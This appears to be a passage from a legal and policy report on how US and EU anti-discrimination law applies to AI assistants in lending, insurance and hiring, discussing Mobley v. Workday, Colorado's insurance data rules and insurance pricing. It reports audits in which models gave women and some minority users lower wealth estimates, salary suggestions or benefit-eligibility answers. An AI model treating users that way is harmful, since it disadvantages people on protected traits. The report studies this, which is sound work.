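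Other tests have found differences in the opposite direction. In 2023, Anthropic gave its Claude 2 model 70 kinds of hypothetical decisions, including ones about loans. Without special instructions, the model tended to favor women and people who were not white, and to disfavor people over 60. Newer models have since replaced those in both experiments, so neither experiment shows how a lender's model would behave today.

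Both experiments also stated the applicant's race. A lender that put race into the prompt would break Regulation B before the model answered, because the rule bars lenders from considering race at all. A real lender would be more likely to leave names and addresses in the file. If the model then treated applicants differently, the lender would argue that names and addresses are neutral criteria and that it did not intend to discriminate. The experiments therefore show that such a model can discriminate, but they test the explicit use of race, which is the form of discrimination the law already handles best.

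Evidence about advice is harder to connect with lending. In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, an audit from October, Mahajan (2026) collected 31,734 responses from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded. Each response answered the same request for financial advice from an invented Indian user. One set of 1,404 profiles varied sex, age, education, employment and whether the user lived in a city. A set of 7,020 added caste, and each profile in a set of 23,310 named one of 777 districts. For each user, the model gave advice and estimated the user's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after the user followed it.

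In the first set, GPT-4o's starting estimates gave men 60.1% more in total than comparable women. Its estimates for after the advice still gave men 46.8% more. Women more often got advice about cautious saving, community support and basic financial literacy, and men about investing and starting businesses. The model's estimates also had people from disadvantaged castes and tribes ending up with significantly less than people from the general category.

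These totals are the model's estimates for imaginary people, so they don't show that anyone lost money. Mahajan notes that they broadly follow real patterns in India, where men have more wealth on average. The effect of naming a district is uncertain. Mahajan reports that it cut the gap after advice to 7.9%, but men still have over 40% more in that set according to the averages in the paper's table.

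Regulation B forbids lenders from discounting an applicant's income because of sex. A lender could not defend the discount by showing that women earn less on average, since *Manhart* rejected that kind of reasoning. If an American bank's assistant filled in a missing income with a lower figure for a woman, and then recommended a smaller loan, the bank would be at serious risk of violating the regulation. The same guess in a conversation about saving would be outside the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

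| Measured difference | Would US lending law reach it? |
|---|---|
| More mortgage refusals for identical Black applicants | Yes, if a lender used the model; the Fair Housing Act would apply too |
| Gemini's suggestions of lower-fee cards to women | Only if Google counts as a creditor, sex caused the difference and the cards were worse |
| GPT-4o's lower estimates of Indian women's resources | Not in savings advice; yes if a US lender used such estimates to assess applicants |
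| GPT-5.2's lower stock allocations for users labeled "woman" | No, because investing is not credit |

The Act gives lenders a reason to run such tests themselves by making the results of some self-tests privileged. Regulators and applicants cannot obtain these results or use them in court, as long as the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. The 2026 rule deleted a reference to prospective applicants, the people most likely to ask a chatbot for advice, from the regulation on this privilege. The CFPB calls the deletion technical, but state attorneys general warned that lenders might become less willing to test how they treat people who have not yet applied.

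## Why may insurers use age and sex where others may not, and does that excuse an assistant?

A bank may not charge Claire more for a loan because she is a woman, even if its statistics support the higher price. In most US states, a car insurer may quote her and Daniel different premiums because of their sex, and life insurers do so routinely. An insurer's costs depend on how likely each customer is to claim, and state laws generally let insurers set prices accordingly. It is less clear whether those laws also let an insurer's assistant give the two customers different explanations, suggestions or help.

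### One price or two

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 young men and 1,000 young women. In a year, 10% of the men and 6% of the women have an accident, and each accident costs $10,000. A premium is actuarially fair if it equals the expected cost of a group's claims. Leaving out overheads and profit, the fair premiums are

men: 0.10 × $10,000 = $1,000

women: 0.06 × $10,000 = $600.

If the insurer has to charge everybody the same, it needs (1,000 × $1,000 + 1,000 × $600) / 2,000 = $800 from each driver. Each woman then pays $200 more than her group's average cost, and each man pays $200 less than his.

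Where the law makes people buy cover, as almost every state does for drivers, the effect may stop there. Where cover is optional, some women will decide that $800 is too much. If half the women leave, the average cost rises to ($1,000,000 + $300,000) / 1,500 ≈ $867, which gives the remaining women a stronger reason to leave. Economists call this adverse selection. *Towards a Universal Framework for Insurance Anti-Discrimination Laws*, by Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz, gives the example of Harvard University, which offered its employees a generous health plan and a more basic one. Riskier employees chose the generous plan, which set off a similar spiral of rising costs and departures. But the paper also cites research showing that such spirals are rare and that some markets are quite resistant to them.

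An actuarially fair premium matches a group's average risk, so the nine in ten men who have no accident still pay $1,000. The premium also depends on how the insurer defines the groups. Suppose the men drive 15,000 miles a year on average, the women drive 9,000, and the risk per mile is the same, so that sex is only a proxy for mileage. Charging 6.67 cents a mile would still raise an average of $1,000 per man and $600 per woman, but a woman who drives 15,000 miles would pay as much as a man who does. *Manhart* rejected group averages as a reason for an employer to charge women more for pensions, but it left insurers free to use them when selling to individuals on the open market.

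### Equal prices for equal risks

State insurance laws forbid "unfair discrimination", which has a narrower meaning than discrimination does elsewhere. Many of these laws follow a model act from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of state insurance regulators. Foley & Lardner's *What Is a Policy Under Unfair Trade Practices Laws* (2021) quotes the main clauses. A life insurer may not discriminate unfairly in price between people of the "same class and equal expectation of life", and a health insurer may not do so between people with essentially the same hazard.

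A life insurer can therefore charge a 40-year-old man more than a 40-year-old woman, because men die younger on average. It would break the rule by charging two equally healthy 40-year-old women different prices for no reason related to risk. The reinsurer Gen Re says the rules oblige insurers to discriminate, in the sense of matching the price to the risk.

Some courts and commentators consider any difference in treatment fair if claims data can justify it. Others object, as Avraham and colleagues point out, that this reading could justify charging African Americans more for life insurance. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court took a broader view of unfairness in 1984, when it upheld a regulator's decision to reject sex-based car premiums.

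In many places, insurers cannot use race, religion or national origin even when these traits predict claims. But *Understanding Insurance Anti-Discrimination Laws*, a 2014 survey of 51 US jurisdictions by Avraham and colleagues, found a surprising number with no insurance law against using them. The survey explains most of the variation between laws by whether a trait predicts claims, whether banning it would cause much adverse selection, and whether using it seems socially unacceptable.

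### What each market allows

| Market | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| US life insurance | Generally allowed | Generally allowed |
| US car insurance | Allowed in most states | Allowed in most states; barred or restricted in California, Hawaii, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Pennsylvania |
| US individual and small-group health insurance | Allowed, up to a ratio of 3 to 1 for adults | Barred |
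| Private insurance in the EU | Not covered by the EU's rule on sex | Barred from affecting individual premiums and benefits in new contracts |

Health insurance has changed the most. Before the federal limits took effect, 37 states explicitly allowed insurers to price individual health cover by sex, according to the Federal Register's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act; Health Insurance Market Rules; Rate Review* (2012). Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers can now vary premiums only by age, tobacco use, geography and family size, according to guidance from the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation. If the youngest adults pay $300 a month, the oldest can pay at most $900 for the same plan in the same place. CMS's *Market Rating Reforms* puts the limit for tobacco users at 1.5 times the ordinary premium. States can set stricter limits.

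The list of states for car insurance comes from Consumer Federation of America (2019) and from Meyer, Martin and Swanson, in *Car insurance rating factors by state*. Both also include Montana, but it has since repealed its 1985 ban on insurers considering sex or marital status in any line of insurance. A state court dismissed a challenge to the 2021 repeal in March 2026. In *State Auditor James Brown successfully defends the constitutionality of HB 379* (2026), the Montana State Auditor welcomes the decision and defends sex-based prices, arguing that young men have far more fatal crashes than young women. But the case mainly concerned marital status. Sellers (2026), in *Married drivers can get a discount says Montana*, reports that the judge required only a legitimate government interest because marital status is not a protected class in Montana. The state's constitution protects sex more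 strongly.

Insurers also disagree about what a driver's sex predicts. After the repeal, the Consumer Federation of America tested four companies that sell about 40% of Montana's car insurance. It found that they charged 40-year-old women more on average, though they didn't treat sex consistently. California's insurance department had found similar inconsistency before its 2019 ban, with some companies charging women more than similar men and others charging them less. Pew Charitable Trusts' *What?* (2019) quotes Dave Jones, the commissioner at the time, calling insurers "all over the map". Some variation is natural because companies have different customers and formulas, but a company can't use the crash record of teenage boys to justify charging middle-aged women more.

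### The Test-Achats ruling

The European Union went further than any American state does now. A 2004 directive forbade insurers to let sex affect individual premiums and benefits, but it let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium made an exception for life insurance, and a consumer association and two men challenged the Belgian law.

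The EU's Council, which represents the member states' governments, argued that men and women may not be in comparable situations if they present different risks. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union answered that comparability depends on the purpose of the law. The directive's purpose was equal premiums, so it was already based on the assumption that men and women were comparable. An exception with no end date worked against that purpose, and the court struck it down, effective December 21, 2012.

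The court did not deny that women live longer. Its reasoning also depends on the aim of this directive, so it does not carry over to age. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) confirmed that insurers could go on using age and disability, which EU law did not regulate in insurance. They could also use factors that correlate with sex, as long as these are true risk factors in their own right. For instance, an insurer can charge more for a car with a powerful engine, even if more men than women drive such cars.

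### Colorado's rules on data and algorithms

Insurers increasingly use information that has no obvious link to driving or health, such as credit scores and shopping habits. Safe drivers in mostly African American ZIP codes often pay 70% more for minimum car cover than similar drivers in white ones ($1,060 against $622), according to research by the Consumer Federation of America that Sellers cites. A 2021 Colorado law addresses this kind of gap.

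Colorado's *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021) forbids unfair discrimination by race, sex, religion, disability and several other traits, but not age. It goes beyond the usual rule that insurers must treat equal risks equally. An insurer discriminates unfairly if it uses outside data, or an algorithm that draws on such data, that correlates with a protected trait and produces a disproportionately bad outcome for that group. The outcome must also exceed the data's "reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes losses and costs. For example, if claims in mostly Black ZIP codes were 40% higher, an insurer might defend premiums 40% higher but would struggle to defend 70%. This test resembles disparate impact, with expected claims as the main defense.

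The law covers marketing, pricing, claims management and underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms). It exempts traditional underwriting factors and established ways of settling claims, unless an insurer tests them as part of a model that also uses outside data.

The detailed rules are narrower than the statute because they require insurers to look only for discrimination by race, while the statute also covers sex. The rules have applied to life insurers since 2023, and the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended them to private car insurers and health plans. Insurers must keep an inventory of their outside data and models, monitor them, and give customers enough information to act on an adverse decision. They remain responsible for what their vendors supply, including models.

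Colorado released a draft rule in September 2023 on how life insurers should test their underwriting, described in Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023), but it had not adopted any testing standard by June 2026. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* (2026) reports that all three kinds of insurer may therefore omit descriptions of this testing from their annual reports for now. The statute also keeps any test results that reach the regulator confidential and bars their use in private lawsuits.

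An insurer's assistant could fall under these rules. If it adapts its sales pitch to purchased data about Claire's shopping habits, it uses outside data in marketing, which the regulation covers. If it responds only to her name and messages, the regulation may not apply, but the statute's ban on unfair sex discrimination in any insurance practice still could.

Other states mostly rely on existing law. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a model bulletin of December 2023, which reminds insurers that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with all insurance laws. Shadow AI Watch (2026) counted 25 states that had adopted the bulletin by early April 2026, and cites an NAIC survey finding that nearly a third of health insurers do not regularly test their models for bias. New York's insurance regulator issued stricter guidance in 2024, in which it expects insurers to check for disproportionate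 effects and look for less discriminatory alternatives. But that guidance concerns underwriting and pricing, so it would not apply to a poor explanation.

Regulators have also begun to inspect insurers' practices. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* (2026) describes a trial scheduled for March to September 2026 that tests a common method for examining insurers' AI. President Trump's order against state AI laws has put that work in some doubt, but state commissioners maintain that their supervision is consistent with federal law, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*.

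### Estimating a customer's race

Insurers rarely know their customers' race, and Colorado's statute does not require them to ask. The 2023 draft would have had them estimate it with a method called BIFSG, or Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, as Troutman Pepper (2023) explains. The method starts with the racial makeup of people who share a surname and adjusts it for the first name and the neighborhood:

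P(race | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race).

Suppose everyone is Black or white, and 40% of people with a customer's surname are Black. Suppose also that the customer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the customer's neighborhood. The weights are 0.4 × 2 × 3 = 2.4 for Black and 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the estimated chance that the customer is Black is 2.4 / 3.0 = 80%. This assumes that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race, which is only roughly true.

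The economist Ioan Voicu tested the method in 2018 on mortgage applicants who had reported their race. Adding first names to the older method, which used only surnames and addresses, improved accuracy for every major group. The overall gain was small, but it was largest for Black applicants, for whom the older method worked worst. When Voicu used the estimates to measure racial gaps in mortgage prices and approvals, the errors were very small.

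A 2014 study for a trade group of lenders was much less favorable to the older method. When the study counted people as Black only if their estimated probability was at least 80%, the method identified fewer than a quarter of the Black borrowers. The two results are compatible because a method can label individuals poorly and still be useful for estimating averages. If 100 customers each have a 60% chance of being Black, about 60 probably are, but none meets the 80% cutoff. A regulator therefore loses less information by weighting customers by probability than by sorting them into groups.

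Neither study used insurance customers, whose premiums often depend on address. The method tends to classify a Black customer in a mostly white suburb as white. If the insurer charges less in that suburb, the test will partly compare neighborhoods instead of races and may overstate the racial gap.

### From the price to the conversation

Suppose Claire and Daniel ask a car insurer's assistant for a quote in a state that allows sex-based pricing. The assistant can quote Claire a lower price than Daniel and explain that her sex is one of the reasons. If they asked why their prices differed and it left this out, it would mislead them both.

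An insurer could argue that the permission must extend to advice, because advice depends on price and risk. A 30-year-old with small children and a 64-year-old close to retirement usually need different life insurance, and an assistant that ignored their ages would serve both badly. The model act's wording also supports the insurer, because its life insurance clause covers rates, dividends, benefits and contract terms but does not mention explanations or sales talk. Even in Europe, the Commission's guidelines let insurers aim advertising at one sex, although insurers generally may not refuse someone a product because of sex.

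The opposing argument is that insurers may use sex because it predicts the cost of claims, but it has no bearing on how clearly an assistant should explain a deductible. If the assistant gives Claire a shorter explanation or suggests the minimum cover because she is a woman, the insurer cannot justify this by a difference in risk.

Help with claims shows the problem most clearly. In the earlier example, women pay $600 for cover that should return $600 in claims on average. Suppose the assistant is vaguer with women who ask whether they can claim, and one in ten of their valid claims never reaches the insurer. Women then receive $540 for their $600, so the price is no longer actuarially fair. The insurer's records will also understate women's valid claims, and the company may mistake the effect of its own assistant for lower risk.

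Sales pressure is just as hard to defend. Some insurers have practiced price optimization, setting prices partly by how likely a customer is to accept them. The Consumer Federation of America urged states in September 2026 to follow Texas and ban it. An assistant could get a similar result without changing any price, for example by pressing older customers harder to buy extra cover because they seldom refuse. Foley & Lardner suggest, as a working definition, that worse treatment is unfair if it does not result from sound underwriting principles related to expected losses. This pressure would be unfair under that definition because it uses age to predict sales rather than claims.

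The case against the wider permission therefore seems stronger, except where a product suggestion follows from the customer's age or risk. But a practice can fall outside the permission without being forbidden by statute. The model act's health insurance clause helps a plaintiff most because it ends with the words "or in any other manner". PocketLaw's *Unfair discrimination prohibited; life and health insurance* reproduces New Mexico's version, which adds "whatever" and applies to any "insurer or person". A court could still read "any other manner" as covering only things similar to premiums and benefits. The life insurance clause is narrower, so a woman who gets poor advice about life cover may have to rely on Colorado's statute or a public accommodation law such as California's, which let the plaintiff in *Liapes v. Facebook* pursue a claim over insurance ads.

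The insurers' permission does not excuse a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI does not bear the cost of Claire's accidents, so it has no risk of its own to price. ChatGPT can accurately tell her that insurers in her state charge women less, but that fact about insurers gives OpenAI no reason to serve her differently.

### The missing audits

No published audit appears to have compared how language models explain insurance, underwrite it or handle claims for people of different races or sexes, though companies are already building models for this work. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) tests a model on underwriting decisions, claims decisions and marketing copy, among other tasks. Its safety tests include information security, fact-checking and compliance, but none specifically compares answers by the customer's identity.

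The closest evidence on how assistants help with insurance claims concerns government benefits. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) compared answers to users of different identities, using a statistical model to find differences that were consistent across questions. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 were less likely to tell women and non-binary users than men that they qualified for benefits, although eligibility did not depend on gender. Newer models have since replaced both. An insurance customer who asks an assistant whether her policy covers an accident is in a similar position, because she may never file a claim if it wrongly says no. But benefit rules differ from policy wording, and an insurer's assistant would normally have the policy to consult.

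The study by Priyanshu and colleagues that found more expensive flight suggestions for wealthy users also covered health insurance, but it varied users' wealth, not their race or sex. *Towards Equitable AI* (2025) examined finance slogans that ChatGPT wrote for audiences of different genders, ages and incomes. Because the researchers asked for tailored slogans, the study can show stereotypes in marketing copy but not whether an assistant would change its pitch without being asked.

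A model can give the same estimate for men and women and be wrong about both. In *InsurAgent* (2025), an experiment with simulated buyers, Llama 3.3 estimated how likely people were to buy flood insurance. It gave 80% for both sexes, about three times the benchmark figures of 26.2% for men and 24.2% for women. It also gave 80% for people who lived more than 60 miles from the coast, against a benchmark of 13.3%.

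Researchers have done more work on insurers' pricing models, though they have seldom used the counterfactual approach. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes the question of whether a woman would pay the same premium if she were a man as underexplored in insurance, partly because answering it requires a causal model of how all the rating factors relate. Such a model would have to cover, for example, whether Claire would also have a different job, car and mileage if she were a man. An assistant's claims advice is easier to test, because the accident and the policy can stay the same. A tester could pose as Claire hundreds of times and as Daniel hundreds of times, describe the same damaged car each time, and count how often the assistant tells each to file a claim.

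## When would tailored career advice break employment law?

An employment agency may almost never use sex to decide which jobs to show someone, although insurers may often use it to set prices. Suppose Claire and Daniel have the same bookkeeping experience, and an agency's assistant sends her to a receptionist vacancy and him to an analyst vacancy because of their sex. The agency breaks Title VII, even if most of the women who use it prefer reception work. The same advice from a general-purpose assistant probably breaks no federal employment law, because whether the law applies depends on who offers the assistant and how directly it helps fill jobs.

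### Employers, agencies and everyone else

Title VII applies to employers with at least 15 employees. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which protects people aged 40 and over, applies to employers with at least 20. Both laws also cover unions and employment agencies. They apply most clearly to an employer's own assistant. If a company gives its staff a chatbot that suggests internal vacancies, the company is responsible for those suggestions much as it would be for a manager's.

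Employment agencies are harder to identify. Title VII's definition covers both finding jobs for workers and finding workers for employers. The EEOC's *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024) notes in a footnote that the age law mentions only finding workers for employers. An assistant that works only for job seekers and has no arrangement with any employer could therefore be an agency under Title VII but not under the age law. If it showed a 55-year-old man only junior retail jobs because of his age, he would have a weaker federal claim than a woman shown only those jobs because of her sex.

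Courts have generally limited the term "employment agency" to those who do this work to a significant degree. The EEOC's brief cites decisions that included a law school's placement office and a training program that helped truck drivers apply for jobs. Other courts excluded a newspaper that only printed help-wanted ads and a physicians' group that listed jobs on its website. According to the brief, screening and referral usually involve evaluating candidates' skills, judging who suits an opening, and recommending them to the employer. A recruiter's chatbot can do all of this in one conversation. A general assistant that tells Claire she might enjoy accounting may have judged her suitability, but it hasn't referred her to an employer.

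Job-matching services, such as the AI jobs platform OpenAI announced plans for in September 2025, fall between these cases but are closer to the recruiter's chatbot.

### Steering and job notices

Steering means pointing applicants toward different jobs according to their group. Title VII forbids an employment agency to "classify or refer for employment any individual on the basis of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin, though it doesn't use the word "steering". The Age Discrimination in Employment Act has the same clause for age. The parallel rule for employers forbids sorting only if it tends to deprive someone of opportunities, but the clause for agencies has no such condition. Claire could therefore argue that the sorting is unlawful even if the receptionist job pays as well as the analyst job. A court might still require her to show some harm, as the Supreme Court did in *Muldrow*.

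Under the EEOC's guidelines, an employment agency that knowingly fills an employer's order for "a man" shares responsibility with the employer, unless sex is a genuine qualification for the job.

The agency's best defense is that it gave Claire what she wanted. In *EEOC v. Sears, Roebuck* (1988), the EEOC showed that Sears hired far fewer women than men to sell expensive goods on commission. A federal appeals court ruled for Sears, largely because it accepted evidence that women were less interested in that work. The EEOC also presented no woman who said Sears had turned her away. The decision helps a company explain a statistical gap, but it doesn't allow an agency to assume that a particular woman shares the average woman's interests. The assistant can leave out jobs with night shifts if Claire asks for regular hours, but *Sears* would do little to help the agency if the assistant left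 them out because it inferred that she is a woman.

Both statutes also forbid employers, employment agencies and unions from publishing job notices that indicate a preference for one group. Under the age law's regulations, an ad for a "recent college graduate" is normally unlawful, while one for "retirees" is allowed because the law doesn't protect younger people from a preference for older ones. A recruiter who publishes an ad written by a model is responsible for its wording. It is less clear whether a private message counts as a notice. If a recruiter's chatbot told Daniel that a warehouse job would suit a young man like him, a court might decide that the message wasn't a published notice, but it would still be strong evidence that the chatbot had sorted applicants by age and sex.

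### The claims against Workday

The leading American lawsuit over AI in hiring, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns software that evaluates applicants for employers. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarizes Mobley's allegations. Since 2017, he had applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening tools and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. He was also turned down for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. His résumé did not state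 his race or age, but it listed a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and a 1995 graduation date. Some employers also required a personality test, and he said people with depression were likely to do worse on it.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 and let him file a new one. In July she allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed. She reasoned that 100 rejections through one vendor's software resembled 100 qualified applicants failing to get jobs with one employer. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because, as in *Feeney*, alleging that Workday knew about harmful effects was not enough.

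### When a software vendor is an employer's agent

Workday argued that it was only a vendor and that its customers made the hiring decisions. Both statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Judge Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, even if software does the rejecting. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program, which takes no part in the choice if an employer sorts applicants by birth date and deletes everyone over 40. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools themselves recommended some applicants and rejected others.

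At the hearing, Judge Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical. A vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue the employers for intentional discrimination unless they knew. Judge Lin concluded that nobody would be liable unless the law held agents liable.

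The judge rejected the separate theory, which the EEOC supported, that Workday was an employment agency. In her view, an agency finds candidates or openings, and Workday did neither. Mobley found the jobs himself on sites such as LinkedIn and dealt with Workday only after deciding to apply.

The EEOC supported Mobley before its policy changed. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the agency later deleted AI guidance it had cited in the case. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC had never filed its own suit over an employer's use of AI, even before the president's 2025 order against disparate impact. Its best-known case about automated hiring, against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, involved a simple rule. The EEOC alleged that the company's software rejected women aged 55 or over and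 men aged 60 or over. An applicant exposed the rule by sending the same application twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only as the younger person. This was in effect a counterfactual audit, and one pair of applications was enough because the rule had no randomness. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

### Can job applicants bring age-based impact claims?

The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that employees can bring disparate impact claims under the age law. Whether applicants can is still in dispute. The relevant clause forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that tend to deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of age. Two federal appeals courts have read "employees" as excluding applicants. One did so in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2016), where the company's hiring guidelines favored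 people two or three years out of college. The other did so in *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), where a job ad for a lawyer set a maximum of seven years' experience, which ruled out a 58-year-old.

These courts relied partly on a comparison with Title VII, where Congress added "applicants for employment" to the matching clause in 1972. Congress never did the same for the age law. The opposing argument is that "any individual" naturally includes someone looking for a job. It also seems odd to let a 50-year-old challenge a neutral rule that blocks a promotion but not one that blocks a job.

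The dispute matters for AI because models learn from features such as length of experience. Suppose 80% of the applicants under 40 have seven years' experience or less, compared with 10% of those over 40. A model that favors people with shorter careers will recommend a much larger share of the younger group, even though it never uses age. Without an impact claim, an older applicant would have to prove intentional discrimination. Even if the applicant can bring an impact claim, the employer has an easier defense than under Title VII, because it only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

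Judge Lin sided with the applicants on March 6, 2026. HR Dive (2026) reports that Workday had relied on Congress's failed attempts to amend the age law, and on the *Loper Bright* decision about deference to agencies. Lin replied that an earlier decision by her own court hadn't depended on deference, and that she could still find the EEOC's long-held view persuasive. Bussing calls Workday's arguments "sketchy" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. That seems too harsh, since two full appeals courts had accepted Workday's conclusion. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that the charitable arm of AARP, the retirees' group, supported the applicants.

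The ruling binds nobody outside this case. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. If that court eventually disagrees with her, the federal age claim will fail for everyone who has joined it.

### The age collective and the California claims

The age claim is a collective action, which people must choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley notify people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. At this first stage, he only had to make substantial allegations that they had faced a common policy. Judge Lin found that the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants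 was such a policy. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares a résumé with a job posting and labels the match strong, good, fair or low. She reasoned that although employers could weigh the labels differently, everyone in the collective had allegedly competed on the same unequal terms.

The group could be enormous. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites a figure from court filings of about 1.1 billion applications rejected using Workday's software. That figure includes rejections by people, so it is not a count of the AI's rejections. In July 2025, Judge Lin expanded the group to include applicants scored or screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. She approved a plan for notifying people in December 2025, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

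New plaintiffs then brought claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, although some of them lived in other states. Judge Lin allowed these claims on June 22, 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she relied on the complaint's new allegation that Workday designed, ran and controlled its tools from its California headquarters. She also relied on a 2023 decision by the state's supreme court that makes an employer's agent directly liable for its own part in discrimination, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove a case against each employer first.

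The same ruling allowed a disability claim based on proxies to proceed. Jill Hughes, who has survived cancer and has asthma, alleges that screening tools can detect medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery in someone's work history. Workday denies this and told HR Dive that its technology evaluates only job qualifications and that it rigorously tests its products to ensure they do not harm protected groups.

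The plaintiffs have not seen those tests. On June 1, a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, Law360 reports. To rely on the tests at trial, however, Workday will probably have to give up the privilege for them.

### The motion to break up the collective

In September, the plaintiffs also asked to represent a class (*Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026). A class normally includes everyone who fits its definition, whether or not they sign up. On November 10, Workday opposed the class request and moved to dissolve the age collective (*Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, Bot Mutiny, 2026), which more than 15,000 people had joined. Judge Lin will hear the motions on March 9, 2027.

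Workday argues that the plaintiffs have no common policy to challenge. Two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday also says that, for the great majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that any of the features scored them. A similar argument defeated a nationwide class of women in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), where local managers had made the decisions. But the Supreme Court suggested there that a biased test given to every applicant would be different, and Judge Lin quoted that passage in 2025. Much therefore depends on whether Workday's features work like a single test.

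The company also points out that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. People join a lawsuit like this because employers have turned them down, so they will report failures with both kinds of employer whatever the software does. A better test would compare the gap between older and younger applicants at the two kinds of employer:

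(R_older,on − R_younger,on) − (R_older,off − R_younger,off),

where R is the rejection rate, and "on" and "off" refer to the feature. Suppose employers with the feature reject 92% of older and 86% of younger applicants, while employers without it reject 90% and 87%. The gaps are 6 and 3 percentage points, so the feature might account for 3 points. Employers that switch it on may differ in other ways, so an expert would also need to compare similar jobs.

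The plaintiffs haven't done this. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age because the data Workday handed over doesn't include it. Workday also says the expert gave no opinion on causation. An expert could perhaps estimate ages from graduation years. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage anyone.

### What the case means for an assistant that advises applicants

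Workday could be liable as an agent because it does part of an employer's job. An assistant that helps Claire choose vacancies or polish her résumé acts for her, and no employer has delegated that work to it. The 2024 ruling therefore gives her no claim against OpenAI over poor career advice.

Judge Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency because it did not bring openings to job seekers or find candidates for employers. Workday won this part of the ruling, but it may matter more for assistants. An assistant that searches for vacancies and recommends five to Claire is bringing openings to a job seeker, and one that also sends her profile to recruiters is finding candidates for employers too. If it does so regularly, Judge Lin's reasoning supports treating its provider as an agency.

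A developer could also become an employer's agent if a recruiter used its model to screen applicants. Unlike a spreadsheet, a general chatbot takes part in the choice when a recruiter pastes in 50 résumés and asks for the best ten. But the developer may not know about this use, and delegation normally requires some agreement. The ruling would more easily cover a product sold specifically for screening. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, so if one of them acted as an employer's agent, applicants in other states might be able to sue it under California law.

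### What audits of career help have found

Researchers have mostly tested career advice by telling the AI who the user is. In *Asking an AI for Salary Negotiation Advice Is a Matter of Concern* (2025), Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked four versions of ChatGPT what opening salary to propose in a new hire's negotiation. They sent each version 98,800 prompts, varying the hire's sex, university and major, and whether the employee or the employer was asking. All four versions gave significantly different figures for men and women. But the gaps by sex were smaller than those for the other attributes, and the largest gaps were between versions of ChatGPT and between the employee's and employer's side.

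In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) had five models advise users on what salary to request. In one published pair of answers, OpenAI's o3 suggested $400,000 to a man and $280,000, or 30% less, to a woman with the same qualifications. A single pair could differ by chance, but in the main results a male Asian expatriate got significantly higher figures than a female Hispanic refugee in 35 of 40 comparisons. A court applying the test in *Bostock* would want to know which trait mattered, but the result doesn't show this because the two users differ in sex, ethnicity and migration status.

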